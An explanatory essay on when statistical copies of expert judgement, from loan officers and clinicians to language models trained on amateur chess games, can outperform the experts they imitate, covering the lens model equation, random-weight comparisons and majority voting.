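# When a model that copies expert heuristics can be trusted beyond the experts' track record

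## What it means to copy an expert

An expert copy is a model fitted to the judgements of human experts. Its builders collect cases that experts have decided, record the information the experts had, and fit a formula that reproduces the decisions as closely as possible. Forecasting researchers call this method "judgmental bootstrapping" or "policy capturing". Psychologists have copied clinicians this way since the 1960s. Banks copy credit analysts, and AI developers now build models that grade work as expert evaluators would. People run these copies on new cases, including kinds of cases on which nobody ever checked the experts. It is harder to tell whether a copy can be trusted on those cases than to tell how well it imitates the experts.

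### A loan officer and her record

A loan officer at a small bank reviews loan applications. Each application is a case, and the facts she can use to assess it are its cues: the applicant's income, existing debts, years with the present employer, and missed payments. From the cues she forms a judgement, say an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default, and she approves or refuses the loan. The outcome of an approved loan, known two or three years later, is whether the borrower has repaid it.

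Suppose the bank now compares her estimates for 600 of her approved loans with what happened. Those loans are her track record, the cases on which someone has scored her judgements against outcomes. (The applicants she refused never got the chance to repay or default, so they are missing from it.) Her tested range is the kinds of cases and conditions that the track record covers, which might be only car loans to salaried people in one town during years of low unemployment. A good score inside that range is at best indirect evidence about how she would judge a restaurant owner in a recession.

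The same limit applies in corporate lending. In *Expert Ranking in Low Default Portfolio Modelling*, Paulls and Greenidge (2017) describe practice at Bank of Scotland Corporate, where modellers sometimes have rating-agency grades for only part of a loan portfolio, because often only the large companies can afford to buy a rating. A model fitted to those grades may therefore miss what causes smaller firms to default.

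### Verdicts, actions and stated reasons

There is more than one thing about the loan officer that a model could reproduce. The most direct is her verdicts. A builder hands her a few hundred old applications, asks for a score on each, and runs a regression with her scores as the quantity to predict:

score = a + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt + b₃ × years employed + …

The weights b₁, b₂ and so on are called her "policy", a term Goldberg (1970) reports in *Man Versus Model of Man*. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) suggests using more than 100 cases when they are real and their cues overlap, and at least 20 when the model's builder can invent cases whose cues vary independently.

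A builder can also fit the model to a loan officer's record of which loans she approved, refused or reduced in the ordinary course of work. Such data are plentiful and require no extra work from her. But a decision reflects more than her view of the risk. She may have had a quota to fill that month or an instruction from head office, and a model fitted to her approvals copies the effects of these along with her judgement.

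The builder can instead ask the expert how she decides. If she says that debt counts twice as much as income and that two missed payments mean rejection, a programmer can turn that into a formula without any regression. This copies her stated reasoning, so it is only as good as her knowledge of how she decides. Armstrong gives the example of a job interviewer who believes she rates candidates on their skills, when their height, looks and accent also affect her ratings. Her own account would omit those influences, but a regression on her ratings could detect them if someone had recorded them as cues.

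### Copying the officer or predicting the default

An alternative to copying the officer is an outcome-trained model. It uses the same cues and may have the same algebraic form, but its builders fit it to what later happened, such as repayment or default, or health or disease. Ordinary consumer credit scores are of this type. Armstrong advises using outcome data if good data exist, since what happened should be more informative than what somebody expected to happen.

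The outcome data needed to build a model often do not exist. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) gives a traditional rule of thumb that the sample for a default model should contain at least 1,500 defaults, though some builders use fewer. A credit-card company can find that many, but a bank that lends to a few hundred large firms in a niche market may wait decades for a dozen. In other fields, experts learn outcomes only irregularly. Goldberg's psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, for example, rates the risk of each caller but only occasionally finds out what happened to one. And sometimes there can be no outcome yet, because the product or policy being judged is still a proposal.

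Bank of Scotland used expert opinion in place of the missing defaults. By the time Paulls and Greenidge wrote, the bank had built three default models on expert rankings. Each ranking exercise involves at least four people, two from the side of the bank that proposes loans and two from the side that approves them. The two sides independently sort the same deals into risk groups, and their representatives then agree on a consensus ranking, which the model is built to predict. The ranking only puts the deals in order, so the modellers have to estimate the overall level of default from another source.

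European bank supervisors call a closely related kind of model a shadow rating model. The regulatory definition, quoted in the Open Risk Manual's *Shadow Rating* entry, is an internal model for which a bank selects and weights risk drivers by how well they explain an outside agency's ratings, rather than defaults the bank has observed. The experts being copied work for another firm, and Paulls and Greenidge remark that the modeller has to work without their reasoning.

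American lending law draws its main distinction in the same place. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a credit scoring system counts as "empirically derived" only if it is based on data comparing creditworthy with noncreditworthy applicants and the lender revalidates it periodically. Every other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system". On the plain wording, a formula fitted to a loan officer's verdicts would be judgmental, even if a computer applied it automatically to a million applications. That seems right, because the evidence behind the weights is still one officer's opinion.

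Saving money is another reason to copy experts, and it can be sufficient by itself. Armstrong cites a 1980 study in which models of 28 commercial-bank lending officers predicted loan defaults about as well as the officers did. Using a formula costs much less than employing a lending officer.

A copy's agreement with the expert is easily mistaken for accuracy. Agreement is how often the copy gives the expert's verdict, while accuracy is how often that verdict is right, which can be checked only against outcomes. In a 1917 study that Armstrong describes, a researcher named Hughes had experienced judges rate 500 ears of corn, then fitted a model to a typical judge. The model tracked the judges' ratings closely, so it would have looked successful if Hughes had checked only agreement. But its ratings had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The judges gave too much weight to the length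 of the ear.

Bank of Scotland could not make Hughes's comparison. Paulls and Greenidge concede that nobody can truly validate the expert ranks until defaults start to occur. They offer two checks in the meantime but call both flawed. Modellers can compare the ranks with the few agency ratings that exist, but this assumes that the agencies are right. They can also check whether experts rank the few firms that did default as risky when given data from a year earlier, but experts who already know which firms failed may rank them as risky for that reason. A model that copies these experts can therefore agree with them almost perfectly and still have no track record.

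### Two kinds of error

How copying an expert affects accuracy depends on the kind of errors the expert makes. Suppose two loan officers each estimate the same applicant's default risk five times, far enough apart that they forget their earlier answers. The true risk is 10 percent.

| | Five estimates (%) | Mean | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 12, 18, 14, 20, 16 | 16 | 36 | 8 | 44 |
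| Officer B | 3, 19, 7, 15, 11 | 11 | 1 | 32 | 33 |

Bias is the distance between an officer's average estimate and the truth: 6 points for Officer A and 1 point for Officer B. Variance is the average squared distance between the single estimates and the officer's own average, and it measures noise. For a fixed true value the two add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

To see why, call a single estimate x, the officer's average m and the truth t. Then (x − t)² equals (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)². Averaged over all the estimates, the middle term is zero, because m − t is constant and the differences x − m add up to zero. The other two terms average to the variance plus the squared bias.

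If we replace each officer with a copy that always returns that officer's average, the variance drops to zero. Officer A's error falls only from 44 to 36, while Officer B's falls from 33 to 1. Copying therefore helps much more when an expert is right on average but erratic from day to day than when the expert is consistently wrong.

The example is simpler than practice because a bank never observes a true risk of 10 percent. It sees only whether each borrower repays or defaults, so it has to estimate bias and noise from many cases. What counts as bias also depends on which experts the model copies. Officer A's 6 extra points are bias if the model imitates Officer A alone. If a colleague leans 6 points the other way, their errors are variation between experts, and a model fitted to both will tend to average them out. Only errors that the experts make in the same direction remain after averaging.

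### What copying removes, keeps and adds

The loan officer gets tired and distracted, and she will sometimes score the same file differently in March and in May. Goldberg wrote that the human judge "lacks the machine's reliability". A formula that copies the officer gives the same score for the same cues every time, which removes variation that carried no information.

A model that copies experts also copies the errors they share. In the Bank of Scotland exercises, the experts were often reluctant, and sometimes refused, to put any of their own deals into the worst group, even after the modellers had explained that the groups were only relative. If a whole panel has that habit, it becomes part of what the model is built to predict. The usual quality controls will not necessarily find it. The ECB (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asks in its guide to internal models that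 banks regularly analyse whether different people label cases in systematically different ways when human judgement determines the quantity a model is to predict. That is a sensible test for disagreement, but it does not detect a mistake that all the labellers make.

Consistency can make a shared error more harmful. Armstrong cites experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against surprising new findings, and he observes that researchers with such findings should hope reviewing stays unreliable, since then a good paper occasionally gets through. Likewise, an applicant whom every officer undervalues has some chance with a human officer who is feeling generous that day, but the copy will undervalue the applicant every time.

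The model also makes errors that the expert would not have made. Some come from the form of the model. According to the Federal Reserve Board, judgemental lending often works by hurdles, so an application that exceeds the maximum ratio of debt to income may be rejected whatever its other merits. An additive formula fitted to such decisions lets a long employment history make up for the excess debt, which the officer would never have allowed. Other errors come from missing cues. The psychologist Paul Meehl's standard illustration is a broken leg, which Armstrong applies to a racehorse. Anyone looking over the field can see the injury, but a model without a variable for the horse's health will make the same prediction as if the horse were sound. For the loan officer, the equivalent might be a story in the local paper that the applicant's employer is about to close.

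The copying procedure can also introduce errors. Paulls and Greenidge warn modellers not to tell the experts beforehand which factors the modellers expect to matter. An expert who hears that turnover predicts default will start to rank by turnover. Turnover then appears important in the regression, so the modeller's guess looks like expert knowledge.

### Origins, 1961 to 1965

The modern idea dates from the early 1960s, when several fields arrived at it independently. Yntema and Torgerson (1961), in *Man-Computer Cooperation in Decisions Requiring Common Sense*, proposed that a person could tell a computer how he wanted decisions made and then leave them to the machine. This would save labour, and they also suggested, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that "artificial, precomputed judgments may in some cases be better" than those the person would make case by case.

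In their supporting experiment, as Armstrong describes it, six subjects judged the "worth" of 180 ellipses that varied in size, shape and colour, under a rule the experimenters had set. The subjects went through the whole set on each of eleven days and learned the correct answer after every trial. On the twelfth day they judged without feedback. Their judgements correlated .84 on average with the true worth, and simple linear models of those judgements correlated .89, although the true rule was not linear. (Goldberg gives the same two figures but attributes them to a single subject.) Models built from the weights that the subjects said they used also reached .89, so in this task the subjects' stated reasoning was as good a basis for a model as their judgements. The conditions were close to ideal for copying, because after nearly two thousand corrected trials the subjects had a largely sound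 rule and much of their remaining error was inconsistency, which a model can remove. A loan officer, by contrast, learns whether her judgements were right only years later, and only for the loans she approved.

Bowman carried the idea into management in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963). For production and employment scheduling, he took the coefficients of his decision rules from managers' own past decisions instead of from a model of costs. According to Remus's *Consistency in Business Games* (1982), Bowman called erratic decisions "variance" and wrong intuitions "bias", and held that variance does more economic damage. By Armstrong's count, the rules improved on the managers' actual decisions in three of Bowman's four companies, which made ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. The theory assumes that the particular managers in a given firm decide well on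 average, so Kunreuther's *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (1969) set out three criteria that must hold for the theory to be valid.

The psychologists Cronbach and Gleser gave the clearest early statement of the limit in 1965, in a book on personnel testing that Goldberg quotes at length. They discussed a proposal to give a computer data on a group of people and the jobs an institution had assigned them, so that it could make later assignments the same way. They expected the computer's decisions to be more consistent than the human ones and therefore somewhat more valid, and they expected a model of several judges to leave out each judge's quirks. But if the judges had "common misconceptions" about the value of some piece of information, they wrote, "the simulation method will also use a less-than-optimal strategy".

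## Why a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert

Cronbach and Gleser expected a computer that imitates human decisions to improve on them a little, even though it learns only from those decisions. Whether a model beats the expert it copies depends on only four quantities, and by 1964 psychologists had an equation connecting them.

### Replacing the loan officer with her own formula

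Suppose the bank wants to copy its loan officer by judgmental bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the resampling technique statisticians call bootstrapping. An analyst regresses the officer's scores for 200 old applications on the cues, without looking up which borrowers repaid. The analyst then multiplies each application's cues by the fitted weights and adds up the results. This sum, the fitted value, is the score the officer would typically give to an application with those cues. The bank uses it in place of the officer's own score, both for the 200 applications and for new ones.

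Suppose the expert gave one applicant a 7 and the model fitted to her ratings gives a 5. If she added the extra two points because a good lunch had put her in a generous mood, the 5 is the better estimate. If she added them because she knew that a short work history is harmless in someone who has just finished a medical degree, the 7 is better, because the model leaves out that knowledge. Overall, the model is more accurate than the expert if it removes more error from her ratings than it adds by leaving out what she knew.

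### The lens model equation

To find out which of them prevails, researchers need some cases with known outcomes. They fit two regressions to the same cues, one that predicts the expert's judgements and one that predicts the outcomes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had pictured a judge as looking at the outcome through the cues, as if through a lens, so the formula that connects the two regressions became known as the lens model equation. Hammond, Hursch and Todd published it in 1964, and Goldberg uses the version that Tucker gave in the same year:

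r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The letter e stands for the environment and s for the subject, meaning the expert.

- r_a is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
- R_s is the correlation between her judgements and their own fitted values. It measures how closely she follows a weighted sum.
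- G is the correlation between the two sets of fitted values. It is high when her weights lead to nearly the same predictions as the best weights, so it comes closest to measuring what she knows about the cues.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, the parts of the judgements and outcomes that the weighted sums leave over. It is positive when her departures from her own formula tend to be right.

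To derive the equation, we first rescale judgements and outcomes so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation r_a is then the average of judgement times outcome. Each judgement and each outcome is a fitted value plus a residual, so multiplying them gives four products. Two of these pair a fitted value with a residual, and they average to zero because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every cue and hence with any weighted sum of the cues. The fitted values have standard deviations R_s and R_e and correlate at G, so their product averages G·R_e·R_s. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − R_s²) and √(1 − R_e²) and correlate at C, so their product averages C·√(1 − R_s²)·√(1 − R_e²), which is the equation's other term.

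The copy returns only the fitted judgements. Their covariance with the outcomes is G·R_e·R_s, and dividing by their standard deviation, R_s, gives the copy's accuracy:

r_m = G·R_e

Subtracting the expert's accuracy gives the gain from copying:

Δ = r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

For the clinicians in Goldberg's test, the averages were G = .68, R_e = .46, R_s = .77 and C = .08. The copy's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. Applying the formula consistently adds .31 × .23, or .072. Discarding the clinicians' departures from it subtracts .08 × .89 × .64, or .045. The difference is .027, close to the average gain of .028 that Goldberg reports. The copy lost more than half of its gain from consistency by discarding some of the clinicians' knowledge. If C had been about .13, the copy would have been no more accurate than the clinicians.

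The equation also limits how much the copy can improve on the expert. If C is zero, the expert's accuracy is the copy's accuracy times R_s, so a copy of an expert with an R_s of .77 can be at most 30 percent more accurate than she is. (The limit is higher only if C is negative, which means her departures tend to be wrong.) The whole gain comes from raising R_s to 1. G does not change, because the copy uses the expert's weights. In Goldberg's data the best weighted sum of the cues reached .46 and the typical copy .31, a gap that greater consistency cannot close.

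G contributed nothing in a 1972 study by Einhorn. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reports that the overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression fitted to survival did predict it from the features the pathologists had coded. A model of the overall ratings could not have helped, because the ratings contained no valid policy to apply more consistently.

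Researchers usually call R_s "consistency", which is misleading because R_s falls both when an expert gives different scores to the same file and when she consistently applies a rule that no weighted sum can express. For example, an officer who always forgives a short work history in new doctors has an R_s below 1 even if her scores contain no noise. Having her score the same files twice helps to separate these two causes. If her two sets of scores correlate at .60, no function of the cues can be expected to correlate with her scores at more than √.60, or about .77, so an R_s of .77 would mean that the formula has captured everything repeatable in her judgements. Goldberg says that ten years of research had found roughly this for many kinds of clinical judgement.

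A bank with no default data can measure R_s, because that takes only the officer's scores and the cues, but it cannot measure G, R_e or C. So it can tell how far the copy departs from the officer, but not whether the departures are improvements.

### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg proposed the method for situations in which the outcomes are unknown, but he needed known outcomes to test it. He used data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them still advanced students, saw only the profiles and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked the task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the whole profile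 mattered. If so, a weighted sum of single scores should have been a very poor substitute for a clinician.

The copies were usually slightly more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on. The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical copy's correlated .31. Of the 29 copies, 25 (86 percent) were more accurate than their clinicians, three tied to two decimal places, and one correlated about .01 lower. If ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves and we ask only whether each case is above or below average, a correlation of .28 means 59 right answers in 100, and .31 means 60.

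Goldberg also fitted each copy to part of the data and compared its accuracy with its clinician's on the rest. When he used half the profiles for fitting, 86 percent of the copies were still more accurate than their clinicians. The share fell to 79 percent when he used a seventh of the profiles, and to 72 percent when he used a tenth, which was only 86 profiles. All the profiles came from the same seven institutions, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of patients.

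Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians improved accuracy more than copying a typical clinician did. The pooled ratings reached .35, while a formula copying them reached only .33. The equation explains the reversal. Individual noise largely cancels in an average, so the pooled R_s was already .89 and the formula had little inconsistency left to remove. Averaging also made any valid exceptions the clinicians shared stand out more clearly, and C rose from .08 to .13. The formula leaves those exceptions out, so it lost more knowledge when it copied the pooled ratings.

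The best single copy did better still, at .43, close to the .46 of the best weights fitted to the diagnoses. But Goldberg needed the diagnoses to pick out that copy. He looked for signs that would identify a good judge to copy when the diagnoses are unknown, and found none that worked reliably. R_s was unrelated to accuracy, and the clinicians who differed most from the pooled rating produced some of the best copies and some of the worst.

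The study measures accuracy against diagnoses by other clinicians, who had more information than the test profile but may have had the same ideas about what psychosis looks like. Goldberg's measure of validity is therefore partly agreement between two groups of experts, and a misconception they shared would have counted as accuracy. He also marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which presumably means that whoever made the diagnosis had not seen the test. The gains in those three were .02, .10 and −.07, an average of about −.02 when weighted by the number of patients. These samples are too small to show that copying fails when the diagnosis is independent of the cues, but they have the cleanest outcomes and don't support the headline result.

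### How large the gain is in other tasks

Many later studies reported the terms of the lens model equation, so the gain can be compared across tasks. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was .55, and their copies' was .64. That is a rise from about 69 to 72 right answers in 100 under the bell-curve assumption.

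Most of those judges were novices, however. Only 27 of the tasks had experts as judges, and there the gain almost disappears.

| Judges | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C | r_m | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, typical clinician | .28 | .68 | .46 | .77 | .08 | .31 | +.03 |
| Goldberg, 29 clinicians pooled | .35 | .72 | .46 | .89 | .13 | .33 | −.02 |
| Karelaia and Hogarth, novices | .56 | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .67 | +.11 |
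| Karelaia and Hogarth, experts | .49 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .51 | +.01 |

(The columns are separate averages, so the gain in a row can differ a little from what its other entries imply.)

Experts followed a weighted sum only slightly more closely than novices did. The larger difference was in C. Experts' departures from their own formula contained some real information about the outcomes, which a linear copy loses, while novices' departures contained almost none. Some of this contrast is an artefact, because Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero for the many laboratory papers that did not report it. C was also higher in tasks where the judges had to find or read the cues themselves (.13 against .03), which suggests that they used information the researchers had not recorded. In those tasks, some of an expert's apparent feel for exceptions may be an ordinary unrecorded cue that a builder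 could add to the formula.

Karelaia and Hogarth also found that replacing judges with models of them improved accuracy more when the outcomes were predictable and the judge erratic, when the judges had little experience, and when the cues overlapped little. They add that such a model can only be properly tested on new cases. Their own figures are somewhat too favourable because the weights were fitted and evaluated on the same cases.

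Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, used a narrower set of studies, excluding those in which judges learned whether they had been right, reasoning that professionals rarely get this feedback. The remaining 35 studies covered 52 tasks, with an average gain of .07. By their count, the copies were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks. Their printed list is a little less favourable, showing 35 gains, six differences of .00 to two decimals, and eleven losses.

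Experts and novices differ again, with gains of .03 and .12 respectively, and the 95 percent confidence interval for experts includes zero. The average gain was .00 in medicine and .02 in business. The high figure for psychology, .14, comes almost entirely from one study in which eight students predicted how other people would score on an attitude scale and an examination. The gap between experts and novices could be due to the tasks, since the two groups almost never judged the same ones. In the one study where they did, on weather forecasting, the gain was .00 on all four tasks.

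Kaufmann and Wittmann then repeated the analysis with a correction for measurement error and similar artefacts, which estimates how large each correlation would have been with perfect measurement. In a subset of 31 studies, the correction raises the average gain from .07 to .23, and in medicine from .01 to .35. Kaufmann and Wittmann regard these estimates as more accurate, though they warn that the two analyses are not directly comparable. There are good reasons to put little weight on the larger numbers. A hospital that installs a copy will run it on cues as they are, errors included. The corrected figures also reverse the main pattern, with experts now gaining more than novices (.22 against .17). But the same reversal appears in the uncorrected figures for that subset (.13 against .02), where Kaufmann and Wittmann averaged the terms of the equation across studies before combining them.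 It therefore comes from the choice of studies or the order of averaging, and an estimate that shifts this much with such choices is a weak basis for expecting large gains.

For experts worth copying, then, the uncorrected evidence suggests a gain of roughly .01 to .03. That is enough to justify replacing an expensive expert with a cheap formula on the kinds of cases the researchers tested, but it is not a large improvement over the expert.

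### Would any weights have done as well?

In 1971 the psychologist Robyn Dawes explained the success of bootstrapping much as Goldberg had. He argued that experts follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that a model of their judgements extracts those principles. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he wrote that he had been wrong. He had begun to wonder whether the expert's weights mattered, so he had a research assistant scale every cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, then choose the size of each weight at random. Across 10,000 such formulas for each task, the average formula was about as accurate as the models of the judges.

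Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. These are the correlations with the outcome as Dawes gives them in 1979:

| Task | Judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
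| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses (Yntema and Torgerson) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

The copy beats the judge in every row. But random weights match or beat the copy in three of the five and come within .01 in a fourth, and equal weights win everywhere. Since the accuracy of any weighted sum is its own G times R_e, dividing by the last column shows how good each set of weights is. For the psychiatric patients the clinicians' weights have a G of about .67, random weights .65 and equal weights .74. Whatever the clinicians knew about the relative importance of the 11 scales, it was worth next to nothing in this task. (The admissions committee in the fourth row looks even worse, but Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for the judge's figure.)

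The reason is that predictions change slowly as the weights move away from the best ones, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, with equal spread, and suppose X deserves twice the weight of Y. Reversing the weights, so that X + 2Y replaces 2X + Y, still gives predictions that correlate .80 with the right ones. If the cues are positively correlated, as school grades and test scores usually are, the agreement is higher. Equal weights do better than a typical random set because they are the average of many random sets, whose individual errors cancel.

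Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, extended the comparison to hiring decisions, using data on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and judgement, and had then combined these into an overall rating. The outcome was a supervisor's later rating of job performance. The simulation kept the seven ratings but combined them using random weights. One version applied the same weights to every candidate. The other drew new weights for each candidate, which made the formula as inconsistent as possible.

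At one of the companies, the fixed random weights had an average correlation of .18 with performance and beat the psychologists in 77 percent of 10,000 runs, according to Yu and Kuncel's summary in the Brunswik Society newsletter (2020). The random weights that changed for every candidate averaged .09 and almost never beat the psychologists. In the other two samples the psychologists did worse, and their accuracy fell within the range of the changing weights, which would have had a fair chance of beating them.

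These results refute the claim that a copy succeeds because it captures the expert's sense of how much each cue matters. In 1972 Dawes still called this claim a "beautiful Pythagorean idea" that he was "not quite yet willing to give up". By 1979 he had concluded that bootstrapping in these studies merely confirmed that linear formulas in general do better than people.

The formulas still depend on expertise. Only the sizes of the random weights were random. Someone who knew the field had already set the direction of each cue, and the chance of getting all 11 directions right by tossing a coin is 1 in 2,048. People had also chosen the cues, and in the hiring study psychologists had produced the seven ratings that the random formulas combined. Dawes thinks experts are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it, a description that fits Einhorn's pathologists. He therefore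 recommends that experts choose the cues and let a formula add them up.

The maximum is flatter in some tasks than in others. Dawes expects the result to hold as long as the cues are not negatively correlated once they are scaled to point the same way. When good values on one cue tend to come with bad values on another, the weights determine which cases rank highest, so an expert who knows the weights can improve the model. In the table, the copy clearly beats random weights only in the ellipse experiment. Its subjects had practised for days and seen the right answer after every trial, so they had learned their weights from outcomes.

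The objection matters more for trust than for accuracy. A formula with arbitrary weights would often have beaten the expert too, so a copy's success is evidence that the expert was inconsistent, but little evidence that her weights were sound. It gives no reason to expect those weights to be right for a new kind of case. A close fit to the expert's judgements is no better evidence, because linear models fit easily whatever the person was really doing, which is why Dawes called them "lousy models of human judgment".

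### Bankers and bankruptcies

The first published exception to the success of bootstrapping came from a study of loan officers. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large banks in Philadelphia, to identify which 30 of 60 firms had gone bankrupt within three years of their financial statements. The officers used five financial ratios they had requested. By Dawes's account, they classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average, while linear models of their judgments classified 72 percent correctly. The difference was statistically significant, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own models. Libby suggested that copying may not have helped because the officers were too skilled and the outcome too clear-cut.

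Goldberg reanalysed the data in the same year and got the opposite result. Many of the ratios were very skewed, with a few firms far out in the tail. He rescaled the ratios so that their distributions were closer to a bell curve, then refitted the copies. This time, 72 percent of the copies were more accurate than the officers they copied. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the average gain in this reanalysis as .03.

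Libby and Goldberg used the same judgements and outcomes, so they disagreed only about the form of the model. The officers may not have treated a firm with ten times the usual ratio as ten times as safe. A straight line fitted to the raw ratio has to treat it that way or else give the ratio less weight for every firm. If so, the residual from Libby's equation was partly sound judgement, and Goldberg's rescaling moved that part into the fitted model. In the lens model equation, this turned some of C into G. An expert's departures from the formula may disappear when the cues are expressed differently, so a model builder would do well to check this before dismissing them as noise.

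The officers did not appear especially skilled. Dawes points out that the unweighted ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80 percent of the firms correctly. Only nine of the 43 officers did better. The task was also easier than lending, because the officers knew that exactly half the firms had failed. A bank can learn rather little from such a sample about a portfolio in which one borrower in a hundred defaults.

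A more flexible formula can capture some of the exceptions that a linear model loses. Kim and McLeod (1999), in *Expert, linear models, and nonlinear models of expert decision making*, modelled experts who predicted bankruptcies and found that nonlinear models captured valid parts of the experts' strategy that linear ones missed. The neural networks now used as AI judges are even more flexible, so linearity is no longer their main limit. But a model flexible enough to fit an expert's exceptions can also fit her noise, and it needs many more judgements to tell them apart. Nonlinear models were not clearly better than linear ones in Kim and McLeod's data. One linear and two nonlinear models did as well as the experts did on average, and the most accurate expert outperformed every model, although a bank without default data would not have known which expert that was.

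## Learning from many experts at once

A bank with forty loan officers can fit a single model to all their decisions instead of choosing one officer to copy. Goldberg's clinicians were more accurate when pooled than a typical clinician was alone, which suggests that this should help. A model of a group can even be more accurate than the group's best member, but only if the experts' errors and the record of their decisions meet certain conditions.

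### Imitation alone is not enough

Numerical judgements are easy to combine, because opposite errors cancel in a regression fitted to several officers' estimates. Choices cannot be averaged this way. If one doctor would operate and another would prescribe a drug, a model that faithfully imitates both recommends surgery half the time and the drug the other half.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that such a model never beats the best expert it imitates. In their set-up there are k experts, and chance decides which of them handles each case. Let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that expert i chooses y in case x. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of these probabilities:

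f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · [f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

For any way of scoring the choices, the model's expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, so it cannot exceed the best expert's.

The model can do better by always giving its most probable answer. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a language model favors its more probable answers. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The learned probabilities are unchanged at τ = 1, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the top answer approaches one.

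In a chess position with one good move and two blunders, one player might find the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make the first blunder. Another might find it equally often but otherwise make the second blunder. On average, they play the good move 40 percent of the time and each blunder 30 percent. At temperature 1, a model that copies this average also plays the good move 40 percent of the time, no better than the players. At temperature 0.1 it plays the good move 90 percent of the time, and near zero it always does.

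Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit majority vote among the experts, and they call it "transcendence" whenever the copy beats the best expert. They prove that a copy can also beat a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes chooses at random. A formula improves on one loan officer's scores in the same way, by removing the inconsistency.

### Chess players rated under 1000

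To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on human games from the chess website Lichess, which recorded about a billion games over ten months of 2023. Each player has a rating that estimates their strength from their results. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and set caps of 1300 and 1500 for two others. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or shown a board.

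Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though elsewhere Zhang and colleagues put the model capped at 1000 nearer 1450. The models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per move, and by over 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is seldom a blunder.

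The effect disappeared at the cap of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games in that set were not diverse enough. In their account, a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. As evidence, they found that players' moves in the same position varied less as the cap rose. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique.

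The pattern could also arise because a small network playing blind cannot get much past a rating of 1500, however diverse its training games are. The models trained under the two lower caps both reached about that rating, and the third model did not exceed it. Separating the two explanations would require training a larger model on the same games, or the same model on a more varied set of strong games.

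Zhang and colleagues also report that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. That experiment does not show transcendence, because it does not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. They claim that the method removes errors, not that it produces new ideas, and they write that it gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

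### Five loan officers and a vote

How much a vote helps depends on whether the experts make their mistakes on the same cases. Suppose five loan officers each decide whether an applicant will repay, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

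The vote is right 83.7 percent of the time, well above any single officer.

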